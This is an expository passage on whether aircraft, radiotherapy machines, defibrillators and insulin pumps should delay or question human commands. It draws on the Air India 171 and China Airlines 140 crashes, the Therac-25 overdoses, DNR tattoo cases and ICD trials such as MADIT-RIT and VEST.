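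Each switch has a lock that requires a pilot to lift the switch before moving it, which is a mechanical form of the two-step command. In 2018 the FAA warned that operators of the Boeing 737 had found fuel switches installed with the lock disengaged. The 787's switches have a similar design. The FAA suggested inspections but did not consider the problem serious enough to order them, and Air India told the investigators that it had not carried them out because they were optional. The airline had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023 for unrelated reasons, and nobody had reported a defect in the switches since.

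In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that an examination of a fuel switch and its locking parts had found no abnormality. News outlets disagree about which aircraft the switch came from. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) says it came from the aircraft that crashed. The New Indian Express's *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) connects the test to another Air India 787, whose pilot had reported a switch defect in February 2026 after a flight from London to Bengaluru. The second account is more likely, because both outlets say that India's aviation regulator ordered the test as an airworthiness check after the February events. If so, the result reveals little about the switches on flight 171. The complete module was still being examined in July.

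The investigators have not assigned a cause or said how the switches moved or whether a person moved them. On the first anniversary of the crash, the Bureau repeated that its preliminary report was not meant to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). Ryan attributes the final report's delay to unfinished analysis of the engines. A court filing in July listed a review of the cockpit recorder and a psychological autopsy, but The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reports that the filing disclosed no findings and did not name the subject of the autopsy.

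The Bureau expected to have a draft final report in October, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). On 18 November the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked it to adjourn the case for two to three weeks. Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) adds that the captain's father is asking the court for a separate, independent investigation. The Bureau had not published a final report by late November.

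### Should software question a fuel cutoff?

Whatever the investigators conclude, the crash raises the question of whether an aircraft should carry out a command to cut the fuel to two healthy engines just after take-off. The argument for checking such a command first is that it is hardly ever right. The aircraft's computers can already detect that the plane has just left the ground, that both engines are producing take-off thrust and that there is no fire warning. They could sound an alarm and keep the fuel flowing for a few seconds so that either pilot could cancel the command.

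Pilots have shut down healthy engines by mistake. In June 1987 the captain of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 that had just left Los Angeles cut the fuel to both engines while responding to an engine-control warning. The aircraft fell from about 1,700 feet to about 600 feet above the sea before the engines recovered. In February 2015 one engine of a TransAsia Airways ATR 72 lost power after take-off from Taipei, and the crew shut down the other one. The crash killed 43 people. A computer that asked the crew to confirm any command to shut down the last working engine might have helped in both cases.

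The strongest reason against a check is that fuel feeds an engine fire, so the cutoff has to work when the crew needs it. But crews normally climb to at least 400 feet before they start the fire checklist, because flying the aircraft comes first. Airliners also have a separate fire switch for each engine that closes its fuel valves. An engine fire rarely requires shutting down both engines, so a computer could obey the first cutoff at once and question only the second. This would cause no delay in an ordinary engine fire.

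Crews sometimes need to cut off both engines quickly, such as before passengers evacuate after a crash landing or an abandoned take-off, so that nobody runs into a turning engine and no fuel reaches a fire. A check that applied only in the air would depend on the sensors that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground, and a crash can damage them. On Boeing airliners, the procedure after both engines fail in flight also starts by moving both switches to CUTOFF and then back to RUN, which resets the engine controls for a restart. A computer that mistook failed engines for healthy ones would obstruct the restart when the crew has little time.

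Whether a check on double engine cutoffs saves lives overall depends on how often crews make mistaken cutoffs and how often the check blocks necessary ones. To take invented numbers, suppose 100 million flights include one mistaken double cutoff at low height, which would kill 200 people. A check that prevents 80 percent of such accidents would save 160 lives on average. Suppose the same flights include 20 emergencies in which the crew needs both engines off at once, and that 20 people die each time the check wrongly keeps the fuel flowing. The check then saves lives overall if it makes this error in fewer than 40 percent of those emergencies. If mistaken cutoffs are ten times rarer, the limit drops to 4 percent. These events are so rare that engineers have very little data for estimating either rate.

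It is also unclear whether a check would have saved flight 171. A pause, like a two-step command, helps mainly against slips, because someone who means to give the command can repeat it. If an electrical fault produced the signal, a pause would help only if it also applied to signals no pilot had caused. A designer therefore needs the investigators' findings before choosing a remedy.

### China Airlines 140: pilot and autopilot pulling in opposite directions

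The Air India switches sent a clear command, but the aircraft on China Airlines flight 140 received two contradictory commands and carried out both.

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. At about 1,000 feet, he mistakenly moved the go-around lever, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away to try again. The engines sped up and the aircraft stopped descending. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode, but it stayed on.

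The crew then switched on the autopilot, perhaps hoping it would return them to the correct landing path. Because the go-around mode was still active, the autopilot commanded a climb. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot countered by moving the whole horizontal stabiliser, to which the elevators are attached, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

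For a while the two roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft continued towards the runway and the danger was hard to notice. The crew then disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added full power. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over but could not hold the nose down. It rose to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed beside the runway less than two minutes after the first officer moved the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

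In most autopilot designs, a pilot can disconnect the autopilot by pushing hard enough on the column. On this aircraft, that did not work in the landing and go-around modes. Such a design can prevent an accidental knock on the column from switching off the autopilot close to the ground. But the autopilot had no way to treat a long, hard push as evidence that the pilot no longer wanted to go around, or had never wanted to.

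Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) listed three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which crews of similar Airbus aircraft had pushed against an autopilot in this way and recovered. In June 1993, ten months before the crash, Airbus had offered a modification that disconnects the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushes hard enough on the column. China Airlines had decided to install it the next time the flight computers needed repair. After the accident, the French authorities made it mandatory.

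The change gives the pilot final authority, as soft protection does. But it also lets a pilot override the autopilot unintentionally, which had happened in an earlier accident. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar were examining a faulty indicator light near Miami while the autopilot held their height. One of them probably leaned on the control column, and the light pressure released the height setting. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and about 100 people died. The force needed to override an autopilot therefore has to be greater than an accidental push but less than a frightened pilot can sustain. An unmistakable alarm should also sound when the autopilot disconnects.

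### Therac-25: a correction that reached only half of the machine

In both aviation cases the machine received the commands the controls sent. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, could lose part of a correction its operator had typed. It gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

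The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours, it aimed a weak electron beam at the patient and spread it out with magnets. For deeper tumours, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The stronger beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place.

In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays although the patient needed electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed return to move through the remaining fields, which were already correct. She had used the machine for months and did this very quickly.

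The software went wrong in the following way:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated the entry as complete. It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. The software was supposed to check for corrections during those 8 seconds. Because of a programming error it checked only while it adjusted the first magnet.
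3. The operator finished her correction after that check but before the 8 seconds were over. The screen displayed the electron mode, as she intended.
4. A separate part of the software read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.

When she started the treatment, the full X-ray beam reached the patient without passing through the target. The fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, and a slower typist would not have triggered it. The manufacturer's engineers tested the machine after the accident, could not reproduce the fault and let the hospital use it again. In April a second patient received an overdose in the same way. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the fault by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough.

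After the first overdose, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation available to the operator was "dose input 2", which meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The screen showed 6 of 202 units delivered, which suggested an underdose, but the reading was low because the strong beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose. The machine classed the event as a pause rather than a full stop, so the operator could continue by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed. She did, and the patient received a second burst. The estimated dose was between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the intended 180. The patient died five months later.

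Her response was reasonable because, in her experience with the machine, such messages were common and usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic told investigators that the machine sometimes produced 40 dose-rate errors in a day. People who see frequent needless warnings learn to confirm them by habit, as with the soft limits on infusion pumps. The video link to the treatment room was off that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear that the patient was hurt.

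The pause was a request for clarification, but the operator's response could not provide any. She had no way of knowing that the turntable and beam settings disagreed, and pressing "P" did not reveal whether she thought they agreed. A useful message would have shown that the beam was set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, with no option to continue.

The Therac-25 could have blocked the treatment without asking the operator what she intended, because a full-strength beam is never right with the turntable set for electrons. The Therac-20, an earlier model, had a similar software error, but its independent hardware circuits blocked the beam. The Therac-25's designers left out those circuits and relied on software instead.

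After the second accident in Tyler, the manufacturer told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. This made corrections harder but did not protect against other errors. Later changes included hardware that could shut off the beam independently, a sensor for the turntable's position, clearer messages, and a full stop after any fault in the dose. The full stop delays treatment by a few minutes, which hardly matters in a course that lasts weeks.

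### The "Do Not Resuscitate" tattoo

*An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Holt, Sarmento and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2017) describes a case in which a Miami hospital received an instruction and could not ask the sender to explain it. Paramedics brought in an unconscious 70-year-old man with a history of lung disease, diabetes and an irregular heartbeat, and a high level of alcohol in his blood. He had no identification and no family with him. A tattoo on his chest read "Do Not Resuscitate", with "Not" underlined and what seemed to be his signature below.

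Under a do-not-resuscitate order, doctors do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation if a patient's heart or breathing stops, but they can still give other treatment. The doctors tried to wake the patient by treating reversible causes of unconsciousness, but he did not recover enough to discuss his wishes.

At first the doctors decided not to follow the tattoo, because they wanted to avoid an irreversible path while they were uncertain. They could still withdraw treatment later if they resuscitated him against his wishes, but they could not correct the mistake of letting him die if he had wanted to live. In the meantime they gave him antibiotics, fluids, drugs to raise his blood pressure and breathing support through a mask. None of this conflicted with the tattoo, and it gave the social workers time to look for relatives or documents.

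The decision troubled the doctors because the man had gone to extraordinary lengths to make his wishes known. They consulted the hospital's ethics specialists, who advised them to honour the tattoo because it was most reasonable to infer that it expressed a real preference. The specialists argued that apparent caution could also be excessive attachment to formality, and that the law sometimes moves too slowly to serve a patient's interests. The doctors wrote a do-not-resuscitate order. The social workers later obtained a copy of an official order from Florida's health department that matched the tattoo. The man's condition worsened during the night, and he died without resuscitation.

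Five years earlier, *DNR Tattoos: A Cautionary Tale* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012) described the opposite case. A 59-year-old man who came to hospital to have part of his leg amputated had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest. He was awake, so his doctors asked him about it. He said that he did want resuscitation and had got the tattoo years before after losing a bet at poker. He had not had it removed because he did not think anyone would take it seriously.

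Two cases, one in which the tattoo reflected the patient's wishes and one in which it did not, are too few to estimate how often such tattoos are genuine. A full sentence with a signature is stronger evidence than three letters, and an elderly man with several chronic illnesses is more likely to have considered the question than a young man playing cards. But a tattoo has no date or witness, and it is much harder to revoke than a form, which can simply be torn up.

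The threshold rule from Horvitz gives a rough idea of how sure the doctors needed to be. Suppose that letting a man die who wanted resuscitation has a loss of 100, and resuscitating one who did not want it has a loss of 20. Following the tattoo is better only if the probability that it is genuine is above 100/120, or 83 percent. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The doctors and the ethics specialists could have agreed on the evidence and still disagreed on the decision, because people weigh an unwanted resuscitation very differently. Resuscitation can break ribs and may leave a patient on a ventilator for weeks, and doing it against a patient's wishes overrides a decision that belongs to the patient.

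### The emergency exception to consent

Doctors normally need a patient's consent before they treat, but the law in many countries makes an exception for emergencies. The exception usually applies when the patient cannot decide, nobody authorized to decide for them is available in time, and delay would risk death or serious harm. Doctors may then give the treatment the emergency requires. The usual justification is that most people would agree to it if they could.

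The emergency exception to consent applies when a patient's wishes are unknown, and it does not allow doctors to override a known refusal. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave a blood transfusion to an unconscious woman after a road accident. She carried a signed card stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor thought she would die without blood and was not certain that the card still expressed her wishes. She survived and sued him. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that he had no reasonable grounds to doubt the card and upheld an award of $20,000 against him, although he had probably saved her life.

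English law is stricter about the form of a refusal. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. A tattoo would be unlikely to meet those conditions. If there is a dispute about a refusal, the Act allows doctors to keep the patient alive while a court decides. Like other fallback states, this one has a drawback, because a patient whose refusal was valid is treated against their will until the court rules.

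Formal requirements let a paramedic who finds an official order act on it in seconds, without judging whether the patient meant it. But many people with firm wishes never fill in the form, or do not have it with them when they collapse.

### When an instruction deserves doubt

The cases differ in whether anyone could undo the action, how unusual the instruction was in that situation, and how much harm a short delay would have done.

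| Case | Can the action be undone? | How unusual is the instruction there? | Cost of a short delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air India 171: cut off both engines | At cruising height, usually; just after take-off, hardly | Almost unheard of with two healthy engines | Very low with healthy engines; possibly high after a crash landing |
| China Airlines 140: go around | Yes, until the stabiliser had moved far | Go-arounds are routine; pushing hard against one is not | Low for disconnecting the autopilot after a sustained push; high for delaying a real go-around near the ground |
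| Therac-25: treat with these settings | No | Corrections are routine; a full beam without its target is never right | A few minutes of a patient's time |
| Tattoo: do not resuscitate | Following it, no; treating first, partly | Very rare as a tattoo, common as a form | None while other treatment works; a lost life once the heart stops |

Whether to doubt an unusual and irreversible instruction should depend on how often people give it by mistake in that situation, compared with how often they mean it. An unusual instruction is not necessarily a mistake, because emergencies also call for unusual instructions.

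The go-around lever illustrates this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots deliberately go around in 2 of every 1,000 approaches and move the lever by mistake in 1 of every 100,000. Only 0.5 percent of go-around commands are then mistakes, and the aircraft should carry them out immediately. Now suppose the pilot pushes hard on the column for several seconds afterwards, which happens in half of the mistaken go-arounds but only 1 in 1,000 of the intended ones. The probability of a mistake rises to 71 percent. On flight 140, the first officer was pushing on the column, so the autopilot had this evidence without asking the crew.

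Whether an action can be reversed also depends on when it is taken, so a fixed list of dangerous commands is a poor guide. Cutting the fuel is routine at the gate, recoverable at 35,000 feet and usually fatal at a few hundred feet. In the hospital, doing nothing was the irreversible choice, so the doctors' principle required them to act. A rule of always choosing inaction would have led to the opposite decision.

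Delay is most attractive where waiting does almost no harm, and the Therac-25 is the clearest example. Radiotherapy patients can safely wait ten minutes while someone checks the beam, so the machine should not have let operators continue after a dose fault by pressing a single key. Delaying a fuel cutoff is far more dangerous on a burning aircraft than on a healthy one, so the check has to tell them apart reliably or leave the crew another way to cut the fuel immediately.

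A machine that delays a command also has to make the delay obvious. If a pilot moves a fuel switch and the engine keeps running without explanation, the pilot may conclude that the switch has failed and lose time on the wrong problem. The display should show which command the machine is delaying, why, and how the pilot can override the delay.

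## Clinical trials and device studies in medicine

Cardiologists have directly tested how long an implanted defibrillator should wait before it acts. They randomly assigned patients to devices with different delays, then compared how often patients received unneeded treatment, fainted or died.

### How an implanted defibrillator classifies a rhythm

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device under the skin of the chest that usually monitors the heart through a wire. It can treat a fast rhythm in two ways. Antitachycardia pacing is a burst of weak pulses, slightly faster than the heart's own beat, that can interrupt some fast rhythms painlessly. A shock stops almost any fast rhythm but hurts a conscious patient.

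The dangerous rhythms start in the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. In ventricular fibrillation the ventricles only quiver, so the patient passes out within seconds and dies without treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is fast but organised. It can cause collapse or turn into fibrillation, but it can also stop by itself.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) relies mainly on the time between beats. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that the device starts treatment when the heart rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed duration. The duration is often counted in beats. With one setting in *Cycle length of nonsustanied ventricular tachycardias among ICD patients*, the device detects fibrillation when 18 of the last 24 intervals are shorter than 250 milliseconds, a rate above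 240 beats per minute. Eighteen beats at 240 beats per minute take 4.5 seconds.

Heart rate alone cannot distinguish a lethal rhythm from a harmless one that is just as fast. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers beat chaotically and can drive the ventricles very fast, but the heart still pumps blood. Rhythms from above the ventricles caused more than 80 percent of the inappropriate defibrillator shocks in one large trial population, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*.

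Many ICDs therefore also check the shape of each beat, and those with a second wire compare the timing of the upper and lower chambers. These checks can fail too. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a 58-year-old woman whose ICD had wires in both an upper and a lower chamber but mistook atrial fibrillation for ventricular fibrillation. While charging for a shock, it delivered a burst of pacing that happened to end the episode.

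### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT (2012) enrolled 1,500 patients who had received an ICD because they were at high risk, not because they had already survived a dangerous rhythm. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three ICD programs with the following delays before treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* gives the group sizes.

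| Programming | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate (500 patients) | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The main outcome was a patient's first inappropriate treatment, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles. The researchers followed the patients for 1.4 years on average.

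| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an inappropriate treatment | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Patients with an appropriate treatment | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| Hazard ratio for a first inappropriate treatment | Reference | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Hazard ratio for death | Reference | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 0.21 means first inappropriate treatments occurred at about a fifth of the conventional rate. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that fainting did not increase in either group.

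MADIT-RIT is strong evidence that waiting prevents unneeded treatment, but weaker evidence that waiting itself saves lives. High-rate programming lowered mortality significantly, but its main change was to leave slower rhythms untreated, and it added only 1.5 seconds to the delay for rhythms of 200 beats per minute or more. Delayed programming tests a long wait better, and its confidence interval for death runs from a 70 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase.

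Appropriate treatments also fell with delayed programming, from 27 to 8 percent of patients. Cardiologists call a treatment appropriate if the rhythm came from the ventricles, even if it would have stopped a few seconds later. If the delayed devices had withheld many treatments that patients needed, more patients should have fainted or died. Many of the "appropriate" treatments in the conventional group were probably unnecessary too.

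### Why waiting helped

Many heart rhythms that look dangerous end by themselves. *RR interval variability in the evaluation of ventricular tachycardia* examined 465 episodes of ventricular tachycardia in 43 patients, and 31 percent ended without treatment. In *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, a study of ICDs with the wire under the skin instead of in the heart, 34 percent of episodes ended without treatment. The share that would end without treatment is probably higher, because the devices treated some episodes that would soon have stopped by themselves.

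Treatment can also do harm. A shock can weaken the heart muscle, trigger a new abnormal rhythm or lead to a blood clot. Pacing sometimes speeds up a tachycardia or turns it into fibrillation, as Awad, Azeez and colleagues (2023) note in *Arrhythmogenicity of anti-tachycardia pacing in patients with implantable cardioverter defibrillator*.

It is hard to measure how much of this harm leads to deaths. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients in which arrhythmias treated with a shock were associated with 20 percent higher mortality, while those treated with pacing were not. But a failing heart produces more arrhythmias and is also more likely to kill the patient, so the shocks may be partly a sign of the disease.

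Randomisation removes this problem from MADIT-RIT, but the trial complicated the explanation. *Myocardial Minimal Damage After Rapid Ventricular Pacing* points out that the groups with lower mortality had received less pacing, a treatment doctors had considered nearly harmless. De Sensi and colleagues summarise a later analysis of MADIT-RIT, which found that for ventricular rhythms of at least 200 beats per minute, the three groups had similar shock rates but different amounts of pacing. For these rhythms, waiting mainly prevented unnecessary pacing. Nobody has established whether that pacing caused the extra deaths.

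MADIT-RIT used shorter delays for faster rhythms, which fits the rule that a deadline should come sooner when harm builds up faster. *Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators for the Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death* cites an estimate that each minute of cardiac arrest raises mortality by 10 percent. At that rate, waiting 12 seconds in a real arrest would raise mortality by about 2 percent, and waiting 60 seconds would raise it by about 10 percent. A 60-second delay is reasonable only because most patients with a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats per minute still have some blood flow.

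### Other trials and current settings

PREPARE (2008) had already suggested that ICDs acted too soon. It set the ICDs of 700 patients to wait longer, until 30 out of 40 beats were fast, to check more strictly for harmless rhythms, and to try pacing before shocks. De Sensi and colleagues report that 9 percent of these patients received a shock in the first year, compared with 17 percent of a control group, and that fainting from arrhythmias did not increase. But PREPARE was not randomised, and it changed several settings together, so it cannot show how much the longer wait contributed.

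ADVANCE III tested the effect of the wait before treatment alone. It randomly assigned 1,902 patients to have their defibrillators detect an arrhythmia after either 18 of 24 fast beats or 30 of 40. At 200 beats per minute, the 12 extra beats take 3.6 seconds. The longer count reduced treatments by 37 percent, without a significant increase in fainting or deaths. Most of the reduction was in pacing rather than shocks.

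Since these trials, doctors have programmed most ICDs to wait longer before treating. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, a Japanese registry study, reports that after MADIT-RIT the recommendation for heart rates between 170 beats per minute and the fibrillation limit was a 60-second delay or monitoring without treatment. In *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023) describe a wait of 30 beats as common, which still means that most treatments start within 10 seconds. They estimate that 7 percent of patients with modern programming receive inappropriate shocks over four years.

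A longer wait can also make an ICD miss fibrillation. The electrical signal in fibrillation is often weak and irregular, so a device that has to count more beats has more chances to miss some. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes one manufacturer's remedy, in which the ICD also reads the heart's signal from a wider area. The device can then recognise fibrillation even when the local signal is too weak to count.

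Raising the rate limit has a similar drawback. In the study of ICDs with the wire under the skin, 2.1 percent of patients had ventricular arrhythmias that were too slow for the device to treat. Case reports describe heart failure and acute liver failure after a slow tachycardia went unnoticed. Such harm seems rare, though. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports on a registry of more than 500 patients whose ICDs treated only rates above 220. Few had symptoms from slower arrhythmias, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming.

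A high heart-rate limit can matter less when a device has better information. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* compared limits of 170 and 200 beats per minute after a trial had ended. The higher limit would have reduced the number of patients with inappropriate shocks when the device had a wire only in the lower chamber, but would have made no difference when it had wires in both chambers.

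An ICD receives new data with every heartbeat, and the danger it detects often passes by itself. These trials support waiting only in systems that share both features. A car approaching a stopped lorry also gets new data, but the lorry is unlikely to move away in time.

### Wearable defibrillators and their response buttons

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) and a wearable defibrillator both wait before treating a patient, but only the wearable device uses the delay to prompt the patient for a response. Kovacs and colleagues report that the vest takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a fast rhythm and another 10 to confirm it before the alarm starts.

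Asking for a response can also delay treatment for patients who cannot give one. ZOLL tells rescuers to stop cardiopulmonary resuscitation while the vest is prompting the patient to press the buttons or warning bystanders away, so an unconscious patient gets no chest compressions during that part of the alarm.

Most alarms end without a shock. The 456 patients in the Swiss registry had 10,653 alarms, of which 72 percent came from signals that lasted less than 30 seconds. None of the false alarms led to a shock, either because the signal cleared or because the patient pressed the buttons. Patients held off the shock in 89 of the 111 recordings of real ventricular arrhythmias lasting 30 seconds or more, and the vest delivered a shock in 17.

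The same pattern appears in *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a European registry of 781 patients. Twenty-two patients used the buttons to stop shocks in 47 episodes, and 24 of those episodes were real, sustained ventricular tachycardias. A button press therefore shows only that the patient is awake, not whether the vest has identified the rhythm correctly.

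### The VEST trial

VEST tested whether the vest saves lives after a heart attack. In *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction*, Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 2,302 patients whose hearts pumped poorly, 1,524 to the vest and standard treatment for three months and 778 to standard treatment alone.

The main outcome was death from an abnormal heart rhythm, including sudden death. It occurred in 1.6 percent of the vest group and 2.4 percent of the control group, a relative risk of 0.67 with a confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.21. This difference could easily be due to chance. Death from any cause occurred in 3.1 percent of the vest group and 4.9 percent of the control group, but that difference was no longer significant after most corrections for testing several outcomes.

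Many patients did not wear the vest. Median wear time was 18 hours a day, and only 12 of the 48 people who died in the vest group were wearing it at the time. De Sensi and colleagues explain that the median combines patients who still used the vest, for about 23 hours a day, with a growing number who had given it up. Alarms may not be the main reason patients didn't wear it, because Swiss patients with frequent alarms wore theirs as long each day as the others.

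Death rates in VEST were much lower during the months when patients wore the vest than when they did not. This comparison is biased because people who keep wearing a vest may also take their medicines more reliably, and people who become very ill may take it off.

The vests in VEST gave 57,451 alarms, about one for every 31 hours of wear, with a median length of 7 seconds. Twenty patients received an appropriate shock and 9 an inappropriate one, so 69 percent of those shocked had a dangerous rhythm. In the Swiss registry, only about 1 percent of alarms came from a confirmed dangerous rhythm. The populations differ, but the contrast suggests that waiting and asking together remove nearly all false alarms before they lead to a shock.

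VEST cannot show how much of this is due to the buttons, because no group wore a vest without them. Sixty-nine patients stopped at least one shock. Three of them received appropriate shocks within a few minutes but died. They may have delayed a shock they needed, or their hearts may have been too badly damaged for an earlier shock to help.

Patients also fail to press the buttons when they should. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* followed 6,043 patients, of whom 26 received a shock they did not need. In 13 instances, the vest misread the signal and the patient did not press the buttons.

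Another possible error is a frightened relative pressing the buttons for an unconscious patient. ZOLL repeatedly warns against this, but Olgin and colleagues describe no instance of it. The buttons do not identify who is holding them, so researchers could miss such a case.

### Does a correct shock save a life?

De Sensi and colleagues argue that doctors prescribe wearable defibrillators more widely than the evidence justifies. European guidelines give only a weak recommendation for selected patients soon after a heart attack and do not support routine use. The devices stopped the dangerous rhythm in all 20 patients in the VEST trial who received an appropriate shock, but six of the 20 died within 90 days.

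In two earlier trials, ICDs implanted soon after a heart attack also reduced deaths from abnormal rhythms without reducing deaths overall. In DINAMIT, 12 patients with an ICD and 29 without one died from an abnormal rhythm, but total mortality was almost identical in the two groups. In IRIS, 116 patients with an ICD and 117 without one died from any cause. A heart damaged enough to fibrillate may also fail in ways that a shock cannot treat.

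The largest recent study, SCD-PROTECT, followed 19,598 German patients with a vest. About 1.3 percent received an appropriate treatment and 0.5 percent an inappropriate shock. These rates are close to those in VEST, but the study had no control group, so it is unknown how many of the treated patients would have survived anyway. Some abnormal rhythms would have stopped on their own, and an ambulance might have reached other patients in time.

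The case for the vest is stronger for patients who already need an ICD but have to wait for one, for example because doctors have removed an infected device. De Sensi and colleagues accept the vest in such cases because these patients have no equivalent protection.

### Asking ICD patients through a phone

Noordman and colleagues propose that an ICD should send an alert to the patient's phone or smartwatch before pacing or delivering a shock, so that the patient could press a button to stop the treatment. If nobody pressed it, the ICD would go ahead. A lost phone or a broken connection would therefore not prevent ordinary ICD treatment, but waiting for a response would delay it.

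The alerts would continue as long as the fast rhythm did. Noordman and colleagues suggest one every 10 seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine, and every five minutes for the following hour, or about 27 alerts in 70 minutes. The intervals could be shorter for faster rhythms. A watch that measures blood flow could reduce the number of questions by checking whether the patient's circulation is stable, and the ICD could override a refusal if the heart rate passed a set limit.

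Patients would also have time to stop driving or climb down from a ladder before a shock. But an alert might distract a driver, and some patients would find it frightening to refuse treatment. A bystander or an attacker could also press the button. A fingerprint check would not prevent this, because somebody could use an unconscious patient's finger, so Noordman and colleagues suggest voice recognition.

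The app is only a proposal. A trial would have to show that the app prevents more harm than it causes. Its possible benefit is smaller than it was before MADIT-RIT, because longer delays already prevent many unneeded treatments with no need to ask anyone.

### Insulin pumps and missing meal entries

Automated insulin delivery systems have minutes to hours to act instead of seconds, but they also depend on answers that may be late or wrong. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose, and a controller adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. In most systems, called hybrid systems, the user enters the carbohydrates in a meal before eating, and the pump gives a larger dose, called a bolus.

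If no meal is entered, the user may not be eating or may have forgotten to enter it. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* adds two other errors, misjudging the carbohydrates and eating something different from the meal announced. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites a study in which people overestimated the carbohydrates in 49 percent of meals with less than 30 grams and underestimated them in 64 percent of meals with 60 grams or more.

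The controller can make up a missed dose later, but if it gives too much insulin, it can only stop adding more. The insulin already under the skin acts slowly and for hours. High blood glucose usually does its harm slowly, whereas low blood glucose can make a person confused or unconscious within a short time.

A late meal entry can be more dangerous than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meal needs 6 units of insulin, which would bring the user's glucose back to 6 millimoles per litre. The user forgets to enter the meal, and the controller responds to the rising glucose with 1.5 units. The user then remembers and takes the full 6. If each extra unit lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per litre, it will fall to 3, which is dangerously low. Stopping a background flow of 1 unit per hour would take an hour and a half to offset the excess. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*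 advises users to reduce a late bolus or leave it out.

The same risk arises when the controller guesses that someone is eating. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAPS, a controller with publicly available code, handles this. When glucose rises unexpectedly, it gives a series of small boluses and reduces the background flow. The insulin starts to work earlier than it would through the background flow alone, but the controller can stop after any bolus if glucose levels off. The small boluses limit the harm one error can do, as dose limits do on hospital pumps.

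Researchers have also deliberately tested wrong entries. In *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm*, adults supervised in a hotel took an insulin bolus that was 30 percent too large. The controller kept glucose above 3.9 millimoles per litre, the usual limit for low glucose, in all but two of the 12 adults.

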